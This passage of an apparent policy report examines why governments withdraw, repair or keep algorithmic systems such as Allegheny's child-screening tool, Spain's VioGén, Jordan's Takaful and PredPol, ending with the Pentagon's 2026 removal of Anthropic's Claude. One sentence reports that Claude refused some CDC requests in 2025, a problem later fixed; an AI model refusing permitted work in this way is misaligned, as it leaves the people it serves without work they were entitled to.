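The Department of Homeland Security did not update its inventory until July. Besides ICE's Hurricane Score, it retired a résumé-screening tool that ICE had introduced in January and a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. FedScoop reported that ICE also reclassified its licence-plate tool as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted the information about its safeguards. The department did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

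ICE used Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers identify people by photographing them, despite missing safeguards. In January 2026 ICE was already using the app but had not finished its impact assessment, FedScoop reported, and it was still using the app after the April deadline. Agencies had about two years to prepare, since the Biden administration had required similar safeguards in 2024. Under that earlier rule, 206 AI uses received extensions of up to a year, according to ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026).

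The high-impact label may become easier to avoid. OMB tells agencies to presume that AI is high-impact when it screens job applicants and is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

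The rule has probably led agencies to examine systems they would otherwise have ignored, and the four changes at Veterans Affairs suggest that some agencies took the reviews seriously.

### What made an evaluation decisive?

Amsterdam's evaluation led to a decision within months, partly because officials had figures for caseworkers to compare with the model's. Without those figures, they could have argued that some bias and some needless investigations were unavoidable. In Los Angeles, Smith had no reliable way to compare policing with and without PredPol, so Moore could treat the lack of proof as a reason to continue.

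A criterion set beforehand also makes a poor result harder to explain away. The Amsterdam team still asked for another year, but it had to request this as an exception to its own test. A cautious evaluation for Baden-Württemberg's police found a moderate effect at best, and whether that was enough depended on how large an effect the police had wanted. The best criterion would specify both a threshold, such as the smallest acceptable rise in precision, and a minimum sample size, so that officials could not wait for disappointing results before deciding that the pilot was too small.

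An evaluator's independence seems to matter less for the speed of a withdrawal than for the credibility of the evidence. Amsterdam's own staff produced the results that ended Smart Check, while PRECOBS stayed in use for two years after Gerstner's independent study. Smith's review gave the public evidence about LASER that the police had little reason to publish themselves. Amsterdam's openness let reporters check its analysis and find a bias against parents that the city had not looked for.

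Agencies probably find it easiest to stop when they have invested little in a system and it is still at an early stage. Amsterdam, Hackney and the Department for Work and Pensions could stop without leaving a gap in services, but the Los Angeles police had planned patrols around PredPol for years. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the cases differ in many other ways and agencies rarely publish evaluations that led to no change.

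An agency may also keep using a system despite poor results until someone outside the agency intervenes. Försäkringskassan rejected its inspectorate's criticism in 2018 and kept its model for seven more years. The Dutch government had used versions of SyRI since 2008 and defended it in court, although media reports suggested that the system had identified only cases officials already knew about. After the government lost, Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, said she would not appeal because the system had not been efficient or effective, according to Redden and colleagues.

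## Why do some heavily criticised systems stay in use?

Oregon dropped its child-welfare screening tool after a critical news story, but Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, the story's main subject, still uses the older tool that inspired Oregon's. A factor that withdrawn and surviving systems share can't by itself explain why some ended. Suppose newspapers had criticised 18 of 24 withdrawn systems and 12 of 16 surviving ones. Both shares are 75 percent, so knowing that a system had bad press would not help a researcher guess whether it had ended. Bad press might still matter when combined with another factor, such as a new mayor, but a researcher can find that out only by studying surviving systems too.

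### Seven factors

Johnson and colleagues looked for differences of this kind among their 40 campaigns, 16 of which had failed to remove the algorithm. They compared algorithms that owners abandoned almost immediately with ones that took months or years to end, and arrived at seven factors:

- Whether the people affected are users or subjects. A customer can refuse a product, but a family may not know that an agency has scored it.
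- What the owner gains from the algorithm. Some owners wanted to spend less on care, or thought that human assessors had too much empathy to cut anyone's hours.
- How many other processes depend on it. An organisation can switch off a stand-alone chatbot more easily than software that allocates benefits.
- Whether the public had notice. If an agency announces its plans early, critics can object before anyone is harmed.
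- Whether independent auditors can get access to the system and realistic data.
- How visible the criticism is, in the press or online.
- What regulators and legislators are willing to do. Vendors also have little to fear if only their customers are liable. In Arkansas, the state paid the whole settlement over its care algorithm, and the developer paid nothing.

Johnson and colleagues identified these factors by reading the cases closely and did not test them statistically. The factors may be better at explaining how quickly an algorithm's use ends than whether it ends. Allegheny's tool, Spain's VioGén and Jordan's Takaful, three government systems that stayed in use despite criticism, provide a small test of the factors.

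### Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, the software searches the county's records on the family and produces a risk score. A call screener considers the score alongside the allegation and decides whether to send an investigator. The county does not use the score for reports of physical or sexual abuse, because state law requires it to investigate all of them.

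On its website, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model actually estimates something narrower, the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge orders the child's removal from home (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Removal is a reasonable sign of danger, but it also depends on which families officials investigate and what judges decide.

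The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited the tool together. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that the tool's design choices can function as policy decisions. One such choice is which records count against a family. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, the auditors found that the county collected too much data, treated people as risky by association and had no mechanism for amending past data. Some of the data concerned behavioural health, which often reveals a disability. HRDAG (2023) quotes the auditors' complaint that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families, who have no way to clear themselves.

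The US Justice Department also took an interest in the tool. The Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023) reported that the lawyer Robin Frank had filed a complaint with the department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. No public finding seems to have followed.

### What the Allegheny evaluations found

Several evaluations commissioned by the county are more favourable. In the latest, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool existed with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises the results. Screeners investigated fewer low-risk children and substantially more high-risk ones. Fewer children were reported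 again within six months, whereas repeat reports rose in the abuse cases where screeners did not use the tool. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates shrank by 32 percent.

This is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the tool caused the improvement. The county changed other policies over the same years, and the later period included the first year of the pandemic. The summary lists three reductions in racial gaps for this study, but only the one for opening a case was statistically significant.

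An independent team reached a less flattering conclusion about the software itself. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared what screeners did between 2016 and 2018 with what they would have done if they had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
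|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Critics can cite the bottom row as evidence that the tool is biased, and the county can reply that no child is subject to the tool alone. The other two rows show that the gap barely changed when screeners began using the tool, which weakens both arguments. These are raw percentages from the tool's first two years, so they don't contradict the Stanford result, which adjusted for differences between the children and covered a later period.

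Data errors can also reverse the findings of such evaluations. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners. After the county supplied corrected data, they found that the tool would have been 2 points less accurate, and decided they could no longer say which was better.

The modest effects may be due to how little caseworkers rely on the scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores. They noticed very high or low scores but seldom changed a decision to match one, usually because they thought the algorithm relied too much on a family's past and had too little information about its present. When staff rarely act on a tool's scores, it can do only limited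 harm, which makes it easier to keep, but its benefits will probably be limited too.

### Why Allegheny kept its tool and Oregon did not

The clearest difference between Allegheny, which kept its tool, and Oregon, which gave its tool up, is in the evidence they published. By the time the Associated Press story appeared in 2022, Allegheny had published an ethics review, a study of how staff used the tool and an earlier Stanford evaluation. Oregon's department mentioned its own analysis only when it gave up its tool. Publicity doesn't explain Oregon's withdrawal, because Allegheny received more of it.

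Allegheny County's tool also had more local support than Oregon's. A Pittsburgh foundation had backed the project from 2014, and the county later advised other governments that were considering similar models. Dropping the tool would have meant disowning a project the county had become known for. Oregon had adapted an idea from elsewhere, one of its own senators was asking questions about the tool, and its officials had a different screening process ready.

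Officials who are determined to keep a tool have more reason to pay for evaluations and publicise them, so their commitment may explain both the evaluations and the tool's survival. The evidence could still have helped Allegheny's leaders by giving them an answer to reporters. Their counterparts in Oregon either lacked such an answer or chose not to give one.

### VioGén and the women it rates as low-risk

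Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women from partners and former partners who have attacked them. After a woman reports abuse, an officer takes her through a questionnaire, and the software estimates the risk that the same man will attack her again. This estimate guides how much protection she gets.

VioGén held 106,549 active cases at the end of August 2026, not counting those in a final period of monitoring (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*). Police rated 21 of the women at extreme risk, 1,157 at high risk, 16,355 at medium risk and 89,016 at low risk. Officers in the national forces and 862 local forces can use the system, as can judges, prosecutors, social services and prisons.

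VioGén's low ratings have caused most of the criticism. About 14 percent of women rated low-risk and 8 percent of those rated negligible reported further harm, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation republished by The Star. Partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after VioGén assessed the women's risk. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low rating.

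That last figure is terrible, but VioGén's ratings can still be informative, because most women receive low ratings. If 84 percent of women are rated low, as in August 2026, and 56 percent of the killings are in that group, then a woman with a higher rating is about four times as likely to be killed as one with a low rating. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different years. It may also understate how well the software ranks women by risk, since police give more protection to those with higher ratings.

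Another problem is that police can override VioGén's risk rating but keep it about 95 percent of the time. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit from 2018 onwards, according to its report *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Officials welcomed the idea but did not act on it. Eticas then audited the system from outside with a foundation for survivors of abuse. Among the women they interviewed, 80 percent reported problems with VioGén and only 35 percent knew their own rating.

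Spain chose to repair VioGén, and the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). In the August 2026 figures, no active case is rated below "low" risk. This partly answers an objection from victims' organisations, reported in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, that going to the police is itself dangerous because abusers see it as a challenge. But the higher minimum rating helps only if women who would once have been rated "negligible" now get more protection.

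A senior prosecutor for violence against women, interviewed that October, called the new version a "good" tool (Bolaños, 2026, *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*). On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced a police assessment that would add indicators such as digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, 2026, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*). The ministry had studied dozens of killings and attempted killings to find new risk factors. But Spain had just held an election, so the next government will have to introduce the assessment (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*).

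### Takaful's secret indicators

Much less is known about Takaful, which Jordan uses to decide which poor families receive cash. Human Rights Watch investigated the program in 2023 and reported that the algorithm ranks applicants using 57 indicators, such as a household's water and electricity use. There is not enough money for every family that applies, so a family could lose its place because an old, inefficient heater made it look better off.

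Jordanian officials have refused to release the full set of indicators used in Takaful's ranking, which makes the ranking very hard for outsiders to test. There seems to be no public evaluation comparable to Allegheny's. Takaful was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote in early 2024, but its status since then is unclear.

### How well do the factors explain survival?

| Factor | Allegheny's tool | VioGén | Takaful |
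|---|---|---|---|
| Users or subjects | Subjects | Subjects, who answer the questions but often don't know the result | Subjects |
| Value to the owner | Makes use of records the county already holds | Ranks over 100,000 women for protection | Rations limited aid |
| Dependence | Low, since screeners can decide without it | High, across police, courts and other services | High, since payments follow the ranking |
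| Public notice | Extensive | System is public, but many women don't know their rating | Program is public, but its indicators are not |
| Auditors' access | Outside researchers received case data | No internal audit by Eticas | Very little |
| Visible criticism | National | International | International |
| Regulation | Justice Department interest, but no known order | EU duties that mostly don't apply yet | No known order to stop |

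The fact that people were subject to these systems can't explain why they survived, because people were also subject to Oregon's tool, which was withdrawn. Visible criticism doesn't explain it either. Public notice and auditors' access show no consistent pattern, since the most open and the most secret of the three systems both lasted. Secrecy may protect a system by hiding its errors, while openness may protect it by producing favourable evidence or making officials look honest.

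Regulation may matter more in future. VioGén is probably a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), because police use it to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. But the Act has put little pressure on Spain so far because it gives older public systems a long transition period.

The explanation that governments value and depend on these systems fits VioGén and Takaful best. Without them, Spanish police would immediately need another way to decide which of 100,000 women to protect first, and Jordan would need another way to divide its aid. Courts faced a similar problem with care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas. Allegheny is the exception, because its screeners could go back to reading the files themselves.

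The seven factors leave out who would be blamed for withdrawing a system. If a minister switched VioGén off and a man then killed a woman it might have flagged, the minister would be blamed for her death. An official who dropped a child-protection score would face the same risk. Keeping a flawed tool spreads the blame among the software, the officer and the rules. This could help explain why Allegheny kept a tool it could do without, although Oregon's officials faced the same risk and dropped theirs anyway.

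### The case for repair

The best argument for repairing a system rather than withdrawing it is that people also make biased and inconsistent decisions, and withdrawal returns decisions to them. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, the ethicists who reviewed Allegheny's plans, went further and saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure", as quoted in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019). On this view, an agency that drops an accurate tool is responsible for the children its staff then overlook.

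A randomised trial supports this argument. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a similar tool in another American county, where teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly chose the families for which a team could see a score from 1 to 20. The sample was 4,681, and the teams looked at the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

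Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams did not investigate more families overall, but they investigated more of the children who were in danger and fewer of those who were not. Workers used their own judgment as well as the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that it saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The researchers' simulations suggest that workers with the tool made better decisions than the tool would have made alone.

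In the trial's control group, teams worked without the tool and investigated Black children much more often than other children, even after the researchers accounted for risk. Teams with the tool investigated Black children with low scores about as often as other children with low scores.

This evidence is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but it has limits. Only 4 percent of the children were Black. Allegheny's summary lists the reduction in hospitalisation disparities from a 2023 version of the trial as statistically significant, but the February 2026 version reports that its estimates for disparities in harm are not. The study is also part of a research program led by two of the people who developed Allegheny's tool, so a replication by another team would be valuable. The result applies to one tool in one county, where experienced staff discussed each case as a group, so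 it would be a mistake to use it to defend a system whose officers accept 95 percent of the ratings.

Withdrawal can also leave something worse in place. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. In Spain, critics told AlgorithmWatch that few police officers had training in gender-based violence, so without VioGén many women would depend on the judgement of an untrained officer. According to AlgorithmWatch, hardly anyone thought Spain would be better off without the system, apart from the far right, which claimed it helped women make false accusations.

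### Objections that accuracy can't meet

Fixing a criticised system works best when its critics share its purpose. Victims' groups in Spain want police to identify women in danger, and they object to VioGén because it misses too many of them. A better questionnaire, more training and more protection for women rated low-risk would answer much of that criticism.

Other critics would object to a system even if it made no mistakes. Johnson and colleagues give the example of surveillance technology, which could violate more people's civil rights if it worked better. A perfect ranking of Jordan's applicants would still leave some families without money if there wasn't enough for everyone. Perfectly predicting which parents will lose their children wouldn't show that the state should have searched years of their medical and welfare records to do so.

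One way to tell these objections apart is to ask whether critics would still object if the model made no errors. In Allegheny, the answer is mixed. The county could let parents correct old records, stop using data that reveal a disability, or delete entries after some years. These changes would address the complaint about permanent suspicion, though they might make the model less accurate. They would not satisfy critics who think families who rely on public services should not face more scrutiny than families who can pay for private ones. However well the model works, the county has more records about families who rely on public services.

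The trial is a good reason to compare such a tool with the process that would replace it before scrapping it. But its results can't settle how much privacy poor families should give up for a lower risk of injury to children. Elected officials have to make that choice in public and should not leave it to the people who tune the model. When critics object to a system's purpose, repeated repairs can become a way to avoid addressing that objection.

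### A new model for Britain's benefit reviews

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is at the stage when this question is easiest to answer. In November 2026 it disclosed to MPs that it was running a live test of a model that helps choose which universal credit claims to review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), which also reports concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants.

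The model feeds a program called Targeted Case Review, in which officials check whether people are receiving the right amount of benefit. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can find overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud. The unit, an advice charity, has worked with researchers at York Law School on how claimants experience these reviews.

A few weeks before the disclosure, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved correct, and how the results differed between groups such as women and disabled people. According to UK Parliament, the DWP replied on 22 October that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the test, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But the DWP did not mention the model or give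 Spencer any of the figures he had asked for.

The DWP could produce those figures by reviewing a random sample of claims alongside the ones the model selects. Reporters used the same comparison to measure bias in Sweden's fraud model. The DWP should do this before it organises its reviews around the model. It has already committed to £14.6 billion in gross savings from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, and it lists more Targeted Case Reviews among the ways to achieve them.

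## What happens after a system is switched off?

Oregon stopped using its child-welfare screening tool in June 2022. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, the state did not reopen the investigations it had closed while the tool was in use. They found that most owners that abandoned an algorithm after putting it into use did not review its past decisions, and most paid nobody for the harm. Switching off a system prevents new errors, but the effect on people also depends on whether the agency corrects old decisions, whether it compensates anyone, what it uses instead, and whether the system comes back.

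### Correcting old decisions

The main exceptions Johnson and colleagues found were cases that were relatively easy to put right. British exam boards knew which pupils' grades the algorithm had changed and already had teachers' grades to use instead. Idaho knew what each disabled person's care budget had been before the cut, so a settlement could restore it. Michigan's unemployment agency could recheck tens of thousands of fraud findings because each was a specific accusation that staff could compare with the evidence.

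A decision is much harder to correct when a score only influenced it. If a call screener saw a high score, read the family's file and sent an investigator, nobody can establish afterwards what she would have done without the score. Rechecking every such case would probably leave most decisions unchanged, so the agency would do better to start with cases where the score conflicted with the rest of the evidence. In child welfare, the most urgent cases would be those of children with low scores whose reports staff never investigated, because some may still be in danger.

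After a system is switched off, an agency can check past decisions for mistakes only if it has kept the scores the system produced. Each mistake it finds could lead to a claim for compensation, which gives officials a reason not to check.

### Who receives compensation

Johnson and colleagues cite two notable exceptions to the rule that owners pay nothing: the Dutch payments to families in the childcare benefits scandal, and the settlement with three disabled Arkansans. Hundreds of other people in Arkansas with similar cuts received no compensation because the settlement covered only those who had sued. Robodebt's victims did better because they sued as a class, so the settlements could cover people who took no part in the case.

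Compensation can also take years to arrive. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what withdrawn systems leave behind, reports that in 2021 the Dutch government had paid fewer than half of the victims it recognised. The government is still paying parents.

Compensation cannot repair some harms. Frimpong reports that youth-protection services removed children from affected Dutch families in more than 1,600 cases. Some of those families might have lost their children anyway, but where the debts contributed, money cannot restore the time they lost together. Johnson and colleagues found no system owner that had compensated people for psychological or other non-financial harm. Australia has since agreed to a Robodebt settlement that allows payments for psychiatric illness.

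People who can show a specific financial loss seem to have the best chance of compensation. A false debt or a cut in benefits has an amount and a date, so lawyers can add up the losses of thousands of people. Someone stopped by police because software had sent officers to that street has no comparable record of loss.

### What outlasted the A-level algorithm

The A-level reversal corrected a huge number of decisions within days, but some of the algorithm's effects persisted. Students take British A-levels in more than 160 countries, and in 2020 the exam boards also used an algorithm to adjust grades abroad. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied what happened in Bangladesh. Starting in July 2021, they interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, nearly all of them twice, and had about 100 informal conversations. They use "imprint" to mean the effects of an algorithm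 that persist after its owner stops using it.

As in England, teachers had to estimate grades and rank their students, and the exam boards did not allow ties. The adjusted results came out on 11 August 2020 and set off protests. Six days later Cambridge, one of the two boards involved, withdrew the results and promised that nobody would get less than their teacher's estimate. The grades of all 33 students rose or stayed the same.

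Nobody graded the students again after the algorithm was dropped. Teachers had prepared their estimates for the algorithm in June, and every teacher interviewed said they would have graded differently if they had not had to rank their students. For example, if two equally good students were on the border between an A and a B, a teacher who had to rank one below the other might give that student a B so that the grades matched the ranking. The student would still have that B after the algorithm was gone.

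The estimates had other weaknesses too. The boards suggested that teachers use classwork and mock exams, but students in Bangladesh typically do most of their serious studying in the last two months before the exams, and few schools had kept detailed records. Schools had to improvise, and some asked students to work through five to ten years of past papers in every subject. Many students copied from the published answers. Teachers also tended to mark mock exams harshly to make students work harder, and many wrongly assumed that the algorithm would allow for this. Where harsh marks had lowered an estimate, the reversal did not raise it.

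Students could not reach the exam boards, so they blamed their teachers, one of whom had 83 missed calls within two hours on results day. Many students later apologised, but most of the people interviewed still felt that the process had treated them unjustly. The boards had paid the teachers nothing for the extra work.

The study shows convincingly that the corrected grades still depended on work done for the algorithm, but it gives weaker evidence of how much this mattered. In the second round of interviews, the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint and asked people to reflect on it, which could have encouraged them to see one. Without a fresh set of grades for comparison, no one can count how many of the corrected grades were wrong. Some of the trouble came from the pandemic, since teachers would have had to estimate grades from poor records even without an algorithm. The ranking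 is the clearest imprint because, according to Ehsan and colleagues, the boards banned ties only to suit the algorithm.

An agency that goes back to human judgement should therefore check what that judgement is based on. A welfare office that drops a fraud model but leaves the old flags in claimants' files has much the same problem as the exam boards.

### PredPol under a new name

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing program, in April 2020. The company behind it renamed itself Geolitica the following March and, Johnson and colleagues report, changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 it sold intellectual property to SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter. SoundThinking still maintained versions of the prediction algorithms when Johnson and colleagues wrote. The digital-rights group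 EFF points out that SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, the other major predictive policing product, in 2018.

SoundThinking now sells patrol-planning software called ResourceRouter. According to the company's annual report for 2024 (*Form 10-K*), the software uses AI to send officers to a location within their beat, and a timer guides them to patrol it for a short period, often 15 minutes. It is unclear how much of Geolitica's code ResourceRouter contains, but it uses the same basic method as PredPol of sending officers to small areas.

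Several functions are new, as are the name and the owner. ResourceRouter shows officers practical information such as gate codes and warrants, and it lets supervisors track how long officers spend in each place. The tracking could give a police force better data for a proper test of whether the software reduces crime. The inspector general in Los Angeles could not tell whether PredPol did, partly because the data on officers' time was unreliable.

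SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled in 2024. The company gave no totals and credited the growth to the new information features, so the growth is weak evidence that police want the predictions. The company supports its claims about crime with praise from police officials, which is weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

One of those officials, the police chief of East Chicago, said that technology let him work with 50 officers in a department budgeted for nearly 100. If he is right, giving up the software would be much harder for East Chicago than it was for Los Angeles, because East Chicago would have too few officers to patrol without it.

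### The Dutch law that followed SyRI

The Dutch government continued combining records from different agencies after it gave up SyRI, its welfare-fraud system. Within months of the 2020 judgment, it sent parliament the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which it had begun drafting before the ruling. Critics called the bill "Super SyRI". The Dutch data-protection authority urged the Senate to reject it in 2021, but the Senate approved it in 2024, and the law took effect in 2025.

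Like SyRI's legislation, the law lets public bodies pool personal data collected for different purposes and analyse it for signs of wrongdoing. Its targets differ from SyRI's, as it covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, financial crime, unexplained wealth, and people whose problems involve both care services and the police. It also lets private organisations such as banks take part in some of the work. The partnerships must have committees that advise on whether the processing is lawful, and must undergo regular privacy audits. These safeguards partly address the Hague court's complaint that no independent body had reviewed SyRI's combined data beforehand.

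The nickname is only partly fair, because the law does not revive SyRI's software and none of the partnerships exists mainly to check benefit claims. But the law also lets the state combine people's records, so anyone who opposed SyRI for that reason has the same reason to oppose this law.

### How often do systems return?

Chappidi and Singh describe the "resurrection" of abandoned AI as likely and give three examples. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, after one killed a pedestrian there in 2018, and later ran them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance program called Safe City, then appointed a new board to oversee it years later. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the rest, which is closer to a repair than a resurrection.

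The word "likely" goes beyond their evidence. They discarded 52 of their 143 candidate incidents, or 36 percent, but only some of them because the system had come back, so the share of known returns must be below 36 percent. However, some of the remaining systems may have returned without anyone updating the repository.

Their survey suggests that systems can also return less visibly. Some practitioners said their organisations might revive an abandoned project if they had more time or staff. Others had found it cheaper or easier to outsource the work, so an agency could cancel its own system and then buy something similar from a vendor.

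Bringing a system back can be justified if the agency has fixed what was wrong. When an agency withdraws a system, it should state what would have to change before it could use the system again, so that others can easily judge whether a return is justified. Chappidi and Singh recommend that developers set out such conditions. Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, told its regulator only that it had no current plans to bring back its fraud model, which leaves it free to do so later.

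### A checklist for withdrawal

Frimpong offers the most detailed plan for dealing with the aftermath. The paper uses the term "AI debris" for the lasting effects of a system on an institution and the people it deals with, and divides these effects into six kinds. Each comes with a question that an evaluator could try to answer from an agency's records, interviews or surveys:

| Kind of debris | What remains | Question to ask |
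|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Work routines built around the system | Do staff still follow steps that assume its output exists? |
| Data | Scores and labels in the agency's records | Do current files contain classifications that the system produced? |
| Capability | Lost skills | Could staff do the task competently without the system? |
| Accountability | Repairs for which nobody is responsible | Can the agency name the person in charge of them today? |
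| Legitimacy | General distrust of the agency | Do people distrust it even if the system never affected them? |
| Equity | Harm to identifiable people | Are particular people still suffering from past decisions? |

After a system is switched off, the data it contaminated may be the easiest problem to overlook. An old fraud flag in a claimant's file can influence the next caseworker, and if the agency later trains a new model on its files, that model can repeat the old system's mistakes.

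To prevent this, Frimpong proposes a 13-step checklist. The agency would first record why it was withdrawing the system, then preserve the system's outputs and the decisions that followed from them. Next it would review errors and near misses, look for the six kinds of debris, give people a way to challenge past decisions, and name an officer responsible for any remaining problems. Finally, it would make repairs, inform the public, and write down what it had learned. For each step, the checklist lists documents an auditor could ask for, such as decision logs or a comparison of staff procedures before and after the withdrawal.

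The framework rests on two illustrative cases. The first is an experimental tool that Amazon used to rate job applicants between 2014 and 2017. It had learned from a decade of mostly male hires and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Frimpong concedes that any lasting effect on Amazon's hiring is an inference, because no independent account describes what happened after the company dropped the tool.

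The Dutch childcare scandal is much better documented, but the worst debts came from the repayment rule, not the risk model, so the families' losses are weak evidence of what an algorithm in particular leaves behind. Frimpong also reports no trial of the checklist in a real withdrawal. The checklist is best treated as a sensible list of things to look for, and the Bangladeshi grades suggest that at least some of them are real.

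Getting agencies to use the checklist would be hard because they would have to produce evidence that their victims could use in court. Frimpong accepts this, and expects that the organisations with the least to hide would be the most likely to volunteer. The proposed answer is for regulators or large buyers to require the checklist, and for the law to protect people who report failures in good faith, as it does in aviation. That protection would need limits, because a rule that kept such records out of court would have left Robodebt's victims worse off. They won a larger settlement thanks to documents from a public inquiry.

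Preserving a system's records also conflicts with many critics' demands that the agency delete them. The groups that sued over SyRI asked for deletion, and Austria's employment service deleted its records after the ban on its job-seeker scores. Deletion stops an agency from reusing the data, but it can also make it impossible to find the people whom a system harmed. A better arrangement would be a sealed archive that only courts, auditors and people seeking redress could use, with a fixed date for its destruction.

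## What happened when US government action took advanced AI models out of use in 2026?

Most systems that governments have withdrawn did one job, such as scoring benefit claims. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can be used for many jobs at once. US government action took frontier models out of use twice in 2026, and both times the models were made by Anthropic, an American company. The Pentagon spent about seven months removing Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over how the military could use it. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two newer models for all customers the same day.

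### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a large language model, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Such models learn patterns in language from huge amounts of data and can analyse documents or use other software to carry out tasks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

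Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

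In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and the surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing law had not anticipated how much AI could expand surveillance.

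The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred AI from domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to "lawful" use, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits.

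If Michael was right about the law, the two restrictions would rarely have mattered. The disagreement was over who would decide doubtful cases. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception, which a commander could hardly accept during an operation. Anthropic did not think a promise to obey the law was enough if the law had not caught up with the technology.

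On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered to help the military move to another supplier.

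At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. On 5 March the Pentagon said the designation had taken effect, as Fortune (2026) reported.

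The trigger was therefore a refusal to change contract terms, not a failure of the model. The government later pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

### Why removal took seven months

Officials knew early that replacing Anthropic's models would be hard. In mid-February one of them conceded that other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer nonetheless gave all parts of the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

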